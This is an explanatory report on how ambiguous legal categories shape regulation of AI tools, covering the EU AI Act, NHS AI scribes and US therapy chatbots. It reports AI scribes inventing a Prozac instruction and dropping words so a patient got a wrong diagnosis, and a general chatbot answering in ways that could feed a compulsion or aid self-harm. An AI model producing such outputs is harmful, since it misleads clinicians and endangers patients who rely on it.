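# How unclear legal categories let AI systems escape or delay oversight

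## How legal categories decide which safety duties apply

Classification ambiguity is uncertainty about which legal category a product or system belongs to, and therefore which safety duties its maker has. This is an old legal problem, but AI has made it more common because many AI systems fit existing categories poorly and can take on new uses with little visible change.

Most safety laws define a category, such as medical devices, search engines or motor vehicles, and place duties on whoever makes, sells or runs things in that category. Legal systems also impose a general duty to take reasonable care, but courts mostly apply it after someone has been harmed. A legislature that wants to require a clinical study before sale, or an entry in a public register, has to decide in advance who must do these things, usually by defining a category.

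In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that rules based on a measurable technical property, such as the computing power used to train a model, make it clear whether the law applies to a firm, help officials apply it consistently, and spare everyone else the burden. But such rules also cover some harmless things and miss some harmful ones, and people can work around them. Their example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants that breeders alter with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also change a plant's genes and may carry comparable or greater risks.

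### The category as a gate

A law applies to an AI system only if the system meets the law's definition. If it does, the next steps are to identify, in order, the system's tier, the duties of that tier, the authority that enforces them and the penalty for a breach.

The European Union's AI Act first defines an AI system, then sorts the systems that meet the definition into tiers. *Article 3* defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), a legal and design study of a chatbot for stroke survivors, gives everyday examples of the tiers. A spam filter has no new duties. Most chatbots have a transparency duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Software that screens job applicants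 is high-risk and needs risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as the use of certain manipulative systems. National market surveillance authorities do much of the enforcing, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), though most breaches would bring smaller fines.

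Whether a duty applies also depends on the date. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for the Act's main list of high-risk uses begin only on 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, by another law firm, DLA Piper. A hiring tool can therefore be clearly high-risk today without any of that tier's duties applying yet.

People often use "classification" for two decisions that are better kept apart. Qualification is the decision whether a system falls under a law at all. Classification, in the strict sense, is the decision which tier of duties applies once the system is under that law. (The wider phrase "classification ambiguity" covers doubt about either.)

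EU medical device law treats whether software qualifies as a medical device separately from how it is classified by risk. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives, set out the qualification steps in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019). The steps cover whether the product is software, whether it is an accessory to another device or drives one, whether it does more with data than store, send or search it, whether it acts for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it meets the legal definition of a device, which depends on a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The MDCG states that the risk of harm to patients "is not a criterion" for whether software is a medical device, and its 2025 revision keeps the sentence. Harm matters only at classification. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis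 or treatment is normally Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A dangerous program may therefore fall outside all of these classes because it does not qualify as a device.

Each law also has its own test for what it covers. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that a chatbot that follows a fixed script can be a medical device without being an AI system under the AI Act. A general chatbot is often an AI system under the Act but not a medical device.

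### Who chooses the category

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker states in labels, instructions and marketing. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if its maker intends it for pressing down a patient's tongue. The AI Act borrowed the concept from product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters explains in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*.

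A claims-based test assigns a system's legal category by what the maker says the system is for, while a functional test uses what the system does or how people use it. Regulators can combine the two. In its *Digital Mental Health Technology* guidance, Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), asks makers of mental health software whether the product has a medical purpose and whether it has enough functionality.

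A few words can decide whether an app has a medical purpose. An app that supports the treatment of poor sleep has no medical purpose if the maker limits it to wellbeing and to problems below the clinical threshold, but it does if the maker also mentions insomnia disorder or promises to prevent depression. Functionality matters too. An app with a medical purpose falls under device law if it processes information with AI, but not if it only shows fixed pages, as a digital book would. The MHRA also compares the maker's wording with how the app is used. If the website mentions only wellbeing but family doctors regularly recommend the app to people with moderate depression, the maker should either treat the app as a device or make sure that the medical use stops.

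A claims-based test lets a firm know its duties before it sells anything, and it protects makers from being regulated for uses they never claimed. A ruler does not become a medical device because a nurse measures a wound with it. But the test also lets the firm choose the category, and the firm has the most to gain from one with light duties. A functional test follows the actual risk more closely, but this makes it less predictable, because a maker may not learn which category its product falls into until customers use it.

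Whichever test applies, the maker usually classifies its own product, a practice called self-classification. It writes the purpose, decides whether the product is a device and picks the class before any official check. The class determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For most Class I software, the maker does this alone. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation, called a notified body in EU law, must review the evidence. A maker that sets the class too high pays for a review it did not need, while one that sets it too low can bypass the review that might have caught the mistake.

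### Four kinds of misfit

Some AI systems fit no legal category. A country might have safety laws for toys, for medical devices, and for websites where users meet one another. If a firm there sold a talking AI companion to lonely adults, none of these laws would cover it, because its customers are not children, loneliness is not a disease, and users don't meet each other through it. Yet each law addresses a risk that the companion carries.

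Some AI systems fit too many legal categories. For example, a ceiling sensor in the flat of an old man who lives alone might detect falls, call his daughter and unlock the front door for the ambulance crew. The device regulator, the telecoms regulator and the office that licenses alarm systems could each have authority over it, and each could require different tests and the reporting of different incidents.

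Sometimes a product's legal category depends only on what its seller claims it does. For example, two firms might license the same program, which compares monthly photographs of a person's skin and circles any changes. One firm sells it as a photo diary, while the other advertises that it identifies moles a doctor should examine. Under a purely claims-based test, only the second firm sells a medical device, even though the program circles the same changes for both firms' customers.

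A product's legal category can also change after it is sold. For example, a recipe app that suggests dinners might get an update that lets it read a glucose meter and propose an insulin dose. Even without an update, a diabetic customer might type her glucose readings into the app's chat box and ask how much insulin to take.

The EU AI Act deals with the update fairly directly. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. Wang and colleagues add that a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) legally becomes the provider if it changes the system's purpose. The customer with the glucose readings is a harder case. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a "personal non-professional activity",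 so her question gives nobody a new legal role.

### Why general-purpose AI strains the test

Unlike the recipe app, which began with a purpose, general-purpose AI has no single purpose that regulators can use to apply device law. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system partly by its "capability to serve a variety of purposes". One chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, suggest what a rash might be and advise a tenant whether to fight an eviction. In most countries, a person would need a separate licence for each of the last two kinds of help to provide them for a living.

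On a claims-based reading of EU device law, the chatbot is fairly clearly not a medical device. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 legal analysis, says that a general tool does not become a medical device merely because it is suitable for medical use or because somebody else uses it that way. Makers protect this position by disclaiming medical advice in their terms of service, but consumers still use the assistants for diagnosis and treatment, which *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* calls the "intended use dilemma".

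Third parties can also make it unclear whether an AI system counts as a medical device. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, a study of the store where OpenAI's customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT, found more than 1,000 versions for health. Over half had a healthcare professional's title in the name or description. None of them had approval from device regulators in the EU, the United States or Australia as of September 2024 (Marsfeldt et al.). Not all of them necessarily needed it, since many may only have given general information. But someone who described their version as a "cardiologist" may have stated an intended purpose without knowing about device law.

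The AI Act looks partly beyond the provider's stated purpose by covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Article 3 ties the intended purpose to what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This partly answers White & Case's objection that the Act does not explain whose intention counts. The more serious limit is that foreseeable misuse does not by itself move a system into the high-risk tier, though it widens what the provider of a high-risk system must plan for.

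Even when a general-purpose system falls within a legal category, it still has to be tested. Wang and colleagues observe that when a program is built for one task, an evaluator knows what to measure and which inputs to expect. Without a specific task, the evaluator knows neither. Regulators may then have a category that plainly applies but no agreed way to show that the system meets its requirements.

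### What can follow from a misfit

A badly fitting category can lead to any of four outcomes, and the same system may go through several of them in turn.

A regulatory gap is a harm or system that no authority has the power or duty to address under current law. The companion for lonely adults would be one if no other law covered it.

In regulatory paralysis, an authority may well have the power to act, but it or the firms delay because the legal category is unsettled. Evidence of paralysis would be a decision that someone put off for that reason; slow policy alone does not prove it. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI. The paper leaves open whether a given AI function is a device at all, and formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases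 Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But Covington also notes that the FDA made policy by precedent during an earlier wait for formal guidance. The first pre-agreed plans for updating AI devices appeared as early as 2020, years before that guidance.

Duties overlap when several laws apply at once. The extra scrutiny might make the old man's sensor safer, or only more expensive. The sensor might also go unchecked because three offices each expect another to act.

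The remaining outcome is timely settlement, in which a regulator, court or legislature decides a product's legal category early enough for the decision to apply to the version people are using. A ruling on a version that the maker withdrew two years earlier settles the law but is not timely.

Two other situations look like gaps in the law but are not caused by unclear categories. The first is a deliberate decision not to regulate. *Emerging shadow health systems* notes that EU device law explicitly excludes wellness and fitness apps. A critic may think the exclusion unwise, but lawmakers considered the matter and chose it. The second is weak enforcement of a clear rule. If a firm openly sells an insomnia treatment without a certificate and the regulator has two inspectors for the whole country, a new definition would not help, because the product's category is already clear.

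A useful test is what an official could do tomorrow under the law as written. If the official clearly has the power to act but hasn't used it, the problem is enforcement. If lawyers disagree about the power, paralysis is at least possible. If the official has no such power, the next question is whether that was intended. *Emerging shadow health systems* describes health chatbots as "not unregulated" but subject to laws that suit them badly, which is a real complaint but a different one from a gap in the law.

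### One program under three labels

Suppose a firm in the EU writes a chatbot that asks people how they slept and suggests when to go to bed. The firm considers three ways to sell it, all with the same code. The duties before sale follow the device classes that Marsfeldt and colleagues describe. *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, by the legal scholar Kostina Prifti, contrasts the liability of product makers and service suppliers after an injury. The maker of a defective product faces strict liability, which means liability without proof that the maker was careless, while the supplier of a service pays only if it fell short of the proper standard of care. The table is based on the assumption that a court would treat the first two versions as products, which has been disputed in court for chatbots.

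| Label | Main duties before sale | Outside check before sale | What an injured customer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing app for anyone who sleeps badly | Tell users that they are talking to an AI system | None | A defect, harm and a link between them |
| Treatment for insomnia disorder (Class IIa device) | The same, plus technical documentation, a quality management system and clinical evidence | Review by a notified body | A defect, harm and a link between them |
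| Sleep-coaching service for general wellbeing, in which human coaches pass on the program's suggestions | No device duties; coaches must work to the standard of care for their trade | None | Harm, a link to the coaching, and carelessness |

The second label would also put the program in the AI Act's high-risk tier, whose duties for medical devices have not yet taken effect. Data protection duties are nearly the same in all three rows because they depend on the customer's health data, not the label. The other duties depend on whether the firm chooses to write "insomnia disorder" on its website and whether it chooses to put an employee between the program and the customer.

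## AI note-takers in the NHS and the definition of a medical device

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it, and drafts the note for the patient's record and often a letter. The NHS calls these tools ambient voice technology. Their mistakes can be hard to spot because the text reads fluently. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was wrongly told they had the damage. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

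The MHRA has authority over the maker of an AI scribe only if the scribe is a medical device. From April 2025, NHS England treated scribes that summarise consultations as devices. In July 2026, the MHRA said that summarising alone does not make a product a device. Both were interpreting the same 2002 regulations.

### NHS England makes Class I the entry requirement

NHS England published its first guidance for buyers of scribes on 27 April 2025. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), buyers had to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and assess the effect on data protection. The guidance also treated a scribe as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose, as Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's briefing. Almost all summaries of a consultation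 have such a purpose. Another law firm, Bristows, calls this reading of the law contentious in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* and says that in effect it covered every scribe. Bristows traces the confusion to the MHRA, which had published ambiguous guidance on mental health apps two months earlier.

NHS England hardened its position in June 2025. According to *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects*, in the health service trade journal HSJ, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards. The local hospital trust, GP practice or individual clinician would be liable for a non-compliant tool. Any tool that summarises consultations needed at least Class I medical device status, the lowest of the four UK classes, according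 to a summary for family doctors by SSLMCs, a group of local GP committees.

NHS England then made the rule a condition for joining a national list. On 29 October 2025, its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) invited suppliers to apply with proof of Class I registration, evidence that they tracked problems after sale, and a short video of each feature. Suppliers declared their own compliance, and officials checked that the paperwork was complete. The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers and had 30 by 8 October.

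NHS England had good reason to want the tools in use. Its *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) cites a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, in which clinicians spent 23.5% more of their appointments interacting directly with patients and appointments became 8.2% shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

Some evidence suggests that the unsettled category slowed adoption. In September 2025 the government said in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that "regulatory uncertainty" was holding scribes back, and Bristows says the same. One trust dropped a planned trial of a major US supplier's tool, according to HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off*, though it seems to have been obeying NHS England's requirement rather than waiting for the category to be settled. Even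 so, by May 2026 GP practices were using scribes widely, and hospitals were running what they described as pilots. The uncertainty lasted fifteen months from NHS England's first guidance, during which scribes were subject to more duties than the MHRA later said the law required.

### The AI Airlock workshop

The MHRA was meanwhile discussing the boundary with the industry through its AI Airlock programme, which lets makers of medical AI work through regulatory problems with officials. On 5 February 2026 the programme held a roundtable discussion, which it called a "simulation workshop". Regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and companies discussed how makers should define a product's intended purpose and keep the product within it. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises the participants' opinions, which are not MHRA policy.

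The workshop considered two real products. The maker of TORTUS, an AI scribe it had declared a Class I device, needed to know when documentation becomes help with clinical decisions. Numan, a digital health company, treated its AI coach as a wellness tool and wanted it to give personal explanations of blood tests. Delegates thought interpreting a customer's own results could bring the coach close to being a medical device.

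Delegates listed verbs that imply a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe", but agreed that single words could not settle whether a product has one. For example, a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but some thought it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity drugs. Delegates also thought that if software tells people definitively that they have a disease, its actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a medical device, and the maker's stated intent or a disclaimer should not be enough.

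The TORTUS discussion raised a problem that a better definition would not solve. Scribes depend on a clinician checking the draft, but delegates feared that clinicians would check less as the tool proved accurate, which they called a "reliance bias paradox". They also noted that there is no established regulatory standard for benchmarking scribes, and that even a low error rate can affect many patients when the whole health service uses a tool.

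### Nine examples from the MHRA

The MHRA settled its position on 29 July 2026 in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which works through nine imaginary products. It kept the maker's intended purpose as the test of whether software is a medical device. Software does not become a device just because it is used in a hospital or uses a large language model.

The first five examples are not medical devices. Example 1 transcribes a consultation, Example 2 summarises it, and Example 3 sorts the contents into structured lists of problems and medications. Example 4 suggests clinical codes, and Example 5 drafts discharge letters that can include information from the patient's record. In every case a clinician reviews the result, and the maker does not intend the software to add its own clinical advice.

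The coding example shows how narrow the boundary can be. If a doctor says "type 2 diabetes", the software may look up the matching code. But if the doctor and patient mention only thirst and tiredness and the software proposes the diabetes code, it has deduced a diagnosis, which the example doesn't cover.

Example 7 is a scribe that works identically to the summarising tool in Example 2, but it counts as a medical device because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". There is a case for a test based almost entirely on claims. A clinician who has read the advertisement may rely more heavily on the summary, and a maker that promises better outcomes should have to show evidence for them. But the two tools would confuse the same drug names equally often, and the patients of a clinic that bought the modestly advertised one would get less protection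 from device law.

The software's function matters more in Examples 6, 8 and 9. Example 6 is a summarising tool with an optional button for "generated insights", which can include possible diagnoses and treatments. It is a device because its maker promotes the insights feature to buyers, despite saying that the product only summarises. Example 9 combines a consultation or dictation with test results and suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review. It shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician must rely on its answer. The MHRA calls this a device even though the diagnoses are only suggestions. By contrast, delegates at the February workshop had thought that wording such as "You may have this disease" did not indicate that software was a device.

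The software in Example 8 saves its notes to the patient's record without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. It is plainly a medical device, but Bristows points out that the MHRA does not say whether saving unreviewed notes would be enough to make it one without the test orders. The firm thinks it probably would, since software whose notes nobody checks is hard to describe as merely helping with administration.

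### Disclaimers, invented content and updates

A manufacturer cannot escape device law by writing "not for diagnosis" on a product that it advertises for diagnosis. The MHRA rejects general disclaimers when the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations. It also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk, behind designing the risk out or adding some other protection.

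The MHRA is more lenient about hallucination, where a language model produces content with no basis in its input. It accepts that a scribe may sometimes go beyond its intended purpose, but says that unintended outputs do not "inherently" give it a new one. The scribe that invented the Prozac instruction recorded a treatment decision that nobody had made, but if its maker had promised only summaries, it would not be a device. The MHRA still expects makers to reduce such known hazards.

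It is unclear who can make companies restrict their software in this way. Bristows notes that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device, but suggests that it might treat a failure to restrict the software as an implied medical claim, which would make the product a device. Bristows also suggests that the failure might breach the NHS's own safety standard for suppliers, and the maker could lose its NHS customers.

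Updates can also change whether a scribe counts as a medical device. The MHRA tells makers to reconsider device status with every change to the product, because language models make it easy to add functions quickly. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA said hospital boards should have a process for reviewing new features that might alter a product's status, and contracts that let them manage changes, including updates to the underlying AI model. A hospital can only review or manage a change it knows about, and a new model may alter what a scribe writes without adding a visible feature.

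### What each status requires

Great Britain still classifies devices under rules taken from an older EU directive. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is normally Class IIa. This includes software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, if clinicians are meant to rely on it when choosing treatment. It also includes software that its maker claims can support clinicians in diagnostic tasks. Most other software devices are Class I.

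| Status | Scribes it covers | Device check before sale | Maker's device duties after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Transcripts, summaries, draft letters and codes for a clinician to review, with no medical claims | None | None |
| Class I | Tools with a medical purpose that do not allow direct diagnosis | The maker certifies its own product and registers it with the MHRA | Monitor performance, correct problems and report serious incidents |
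| Class IIa | Tools that allow direct diagnosis | An outside organisation certifies the product | The same as Class I |

The MHRA does not assign its examples to classes, but a claim that a scribe "guides diagnosis" seems to fit the description of supporting a clinician's diagnostic work. If so, a single advertising claim could move a summarising tool from no device duties to Class IIa, skipping the class that NHS England had required for most of the previous year.

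The answer may also differ in Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies. Bristows says the EU has no definitive guidance on scribes, despite long-standing rumours that a committee on borderline products is considering a case from Norway.

### What Class I had bought

Scribes with a medical purpose remain devices, so Stanciuc is too broad in writing that the MHRA's position leaves scribes outside the system that would test them before deployment. The claim also overstates what Class I provided. In its registry notice, NHS England asked for Class I "accreditation", but suppliers registered on the basis of their own declarations, with no outside test of accuracy. Delegates at the Airlock workshop worried about this misunderstanding and wanted the MHRA to explain that a device class is not a "quality stamp".

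Class I status did not prevent serious errors. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool in Class I, the low-risk class, produced false diagnoses for a patient. A clinician was supposed to review its output, but the GP practice apparently let the errors into the record. According to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), patients' reports of scribe errors prompted its research. That research was under way by April 2026, when NHS England still required Class I status, though some of the errors may have come from tools that did not meet the requirement.

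Class I status still gave makers legal duties after sale, which the MHRA could enforce. The MHRA collects reports of device problems through its Yellow Card scheme, and had told GPs to use it for suspected AI inaccuracies, according to a reader's comment at Pulse (2025), a magazine for GPs. HSJ (2026) found that the scheme had received only five reports about scribes in the year to the start of May. When the journal looked up the 23 suppliers then on the NHS registry, it found only three on the reporting website. The MHRA said that people could have used a separate form, and added the other 20 suppliers after the journal asked.

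Scribes that are not devices still have duties if the NHS in England buys them. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which the agency revised on the day of the MHRA's announcement, leaves device status to the MHRA but keeps the health service's own requirements:

- The supplier must produce a clinical safety case under a standard called DCB0129.
- The hospital or practice must complete its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan under a companion standard, DCB0160.
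- The buyer must assess the effect on data protection, and the supplier must complete an NHS assessment of its technology.
- Clinicians must review and approve what the scribe writes before anyone acts on it.

These duties overlap with much of what Class I requires, and the safety cases are more specific to the hospital where the tool is used. The main difference is who supervises. According to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026), the local NHS organisation is responsible for all assurance and decisions. If a hospital discovers that a scribe regularly drops the word "null", it can complain, stop using the tool or enforce its contract. But if the scribe is not a medical device, its maker has no duty under device law to warn the MHRA, which could alert every other hospital that uses it.

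### Reactions to the decision

Suppliers were pleased. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, describes device status for scribes as a "cautionary, interim position" and argues that a scribe should not face the same requirements as an algorithm that reads diagnostic images. The comparison is a little unfair, because under the old position a scribe could be Class I, while software that allows direct diagnosis was normally Class IIa. techUK also points out that trusts can still demand device status when they buy. A supplier selling across the NHS may therefore still face different rules from one hospital to the next.

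Critics were more concerned about the lack of national oversight. Stanciuc names Patients Association chief executive Rachel Power, London GP Shier Ziser Dawood and Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University among those raising concerns. Healthwatch England warned that errors may stay in a patient's record unless the patient notices them. Relying on patients to catch errors is a weak safeguard, since they may not know what the doctor meant to write. This weakness matters more if clinicians come to trust the drafts and stop checking them.

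The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body the government announced in September 2025, published its recommendations a year later. One was that the MHRA should advise makers of AI devices on human factors, meaning how people behave when they use a product. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, welcomed the idea in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*. But the advice would be for makers of devices, and most scribes that only summarise no longer count as devices, even though they depend heavily on a clinician's attention.

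HSSIB has begun its own investigation of AI scribes in hospitals. It says in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to rely on. It expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

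## Therapy chatbots between wellness app and medical device

A therapy chatbot talks directly to a person who may be ill, usually with no clinician involved, whereas a clinician should check what an AI scribe writes. The conversation may turn to panic, grief or suicide. In the United States, whether the FDA oversees such a chatbot depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. The maker can usually start selling it at once if it offers help with stress, but normally needs the FDA's authorisation first if it offers to treat an anxiety disorder.

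### The device definition and two exclusions

US law defines a device as an instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing a disease or other condition, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Articles that work mainly through chemical action in the body are normally classed as drugs. The US term "intended use" corresponds to "intended purpose" in EU and British law.

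The legal definition of a medical device does not list software. The FDA began treating some medical programs as devices in the late 1980s, and in December 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software through the 21st Century Cures Act. One exclusion covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. According to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), for example, a maker may claim that its product helps people relax or manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The statute sets no limit on risk for this exclusion, so a program can meet its terms even if it turns out to harm people.

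The FDA also leaves alone some software that mentions disease. One of its examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, with the claim that a healthy routine "may help living well with anxiety". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) classes this as enforcement discretion, which means the FDA chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply.

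Another exclusion is for clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
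- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A therapy chatbot that advises patients does not qualify for this exclusion. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The exclusion is based on the idea that professionals can check the software's advice against their own training and judgment, which most patients cannot do. A program that lists treatments for depression may therefore escape device law if a psychiatrist reads the list, but not if a patient does.

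However, the FDA does not enforce its rules for every app that counts as a medical device. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation by an FDA official, describes three apps. The first sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and is not a device. The second offers a coping technique, the "Skill of the Day", to people with diagnosed anxiety. It is a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules for it. The third delivers behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside a clinician's treatment, and the FDA regulates it in full.

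### The two guidances of 6 January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on both exclusions without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The table draws on *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), by two FDA lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger, and *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

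| Subject | Before | Since 6 January 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a clinician a single recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions | Enforcement discretion |
| Scores for a patient's risk of disease | A device | The FDA does not enforce the rules for some scores, such as the risk of future heart problems, but still does for a prediction about the next 24 hours | Enforcement discretion |
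| Patient information that decision-support software can use | Information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance | New reading of the statute |
| What the maker should tell clinicians about the method | A detailed account | A summary suited to the user | New reading of the statute |
| Matching patients to a cancer drug's approved use | A device | Not a device | New reading of the statute |
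| Wearables that estimate blood pressure and similar measures | The FDA had called blood pressure estimates inherently medical | Can be wellness products if the maker avoids medical claims and validates any values that look clinical | Enforcement discretion for the wearable, new reading of the exclusion for software |

The statute did not change, and guidance binds neither the FDA nor companies. Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, so, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, the FDA can decide later to enforce the requirements. They find it unclear why the agency did not interpret the exclusion more broadly instead.

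Lawyers disagree about how much these changes matter. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental one in the decision-support rules. The effect probably depends on the product. Makers of wristbands that estimate blood pressure saw a large change. Little changed for makers of therapy chatbots, because the decision-support changes concern software for clinicians and the main wellness change concerns sensors.

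The FDA reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January without changing its enforcement policy or its position on patient software. The new version still refers makers of patient software to a 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation that the agency had withdrawn on 7 January.

The wellness guidance is also hard to apply to chatbots. The Congressional Research Service notes that it does not specifically address AI products. The FDA's policy of leaving wellness products alone covers only low-risk ones, and its examples of higher risk are physical, such as lasers, implants, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain. A chatbot can do harm without being invasive, for example by encouraging a delusion. But the FDA also tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy. A maker could reasonably conclude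 either that its chatbot is low-risk or that it is not.

In its passage on sensors, the FDA adds that a product loses wellness status if its user interface refers to specific diseases. A wristband's maker can meet this condition by controlling every word on the screen, but a chatbot's maker would find that much harder, since a customer can bring up any disease and the program will probably answer.

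### The advisory committee of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, two months before the new guidance, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's briefing for the meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind, while tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market. Most commercial products were consumer wellness apps that the FDA had never reviewed, and the agency acknowledged that users may not know the difference between these and authorised devices.

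The briefing lists risks that a testing programme would have to cover. A chatbot may invent information or fail to pass on something medically important. A patient may misread its replies or become more ill while using it, and their doctor may not know that they use it. The FDA wanted advice on how these risks differ depending on whether a professional supervises the chatbot or it works alone.

The FDA can agree to a plan for updates in advance, so that a maker need not apply again for each change. Guerrieri also asked how specific such a plan could be for generative AI, and what limits it should set on automatic updates.

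The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The limit was sensible for a committee on devices, but it set aside the general chatbots that many people already confide in. The FDA also said that its briefing proposed no policy. Nine months later, in August 2026, the agency's discussion paper still did not settle when an AI function counts as a device.

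### Woebot, Ash and general chatbots

The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot in 2017 to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly through replies that people had written in advance. Her company had sought FDA authorisation when it closed the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the app closed mainly because the FDA's requirements were costly and difficult to meet. She also wanted to use large language models, but said the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate them.

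Her explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that had to meet the requirements, and money may have run short for other reasons too. Pear Therapeutics won FDA authorisation for its addiction treatment app but went bankrupt in 2023 after struggling to get insurers to pay. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, changed its payment rules for authorised behavioural therapy devices only in 2025, according to Guerrieri. Woebot also had to compete with free chatbots that could talk about anything.

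Ash is a chatbot that its maker, Slingshot AI, describes as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. Its website says that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. In a presentation to the FDA's committee, the company asked the agency to apply its existing wellness guidance to products like Ash, arguing that the remaining risk is low and that the benefits of access outweigh it.

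The presentation compares Ash with an unnamed general chatbot. A user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks both chatbots for advice on washing their hands while travelling. The general chatbot suggests supplies to pack and places to stop, which might feed the compulsion, while Ash asks about the trip and how the user has coped before. Another user, who has just lost a job and a partner, asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The general chatbot names the building, while Ash first asks whether the user is thinking of self-harm.

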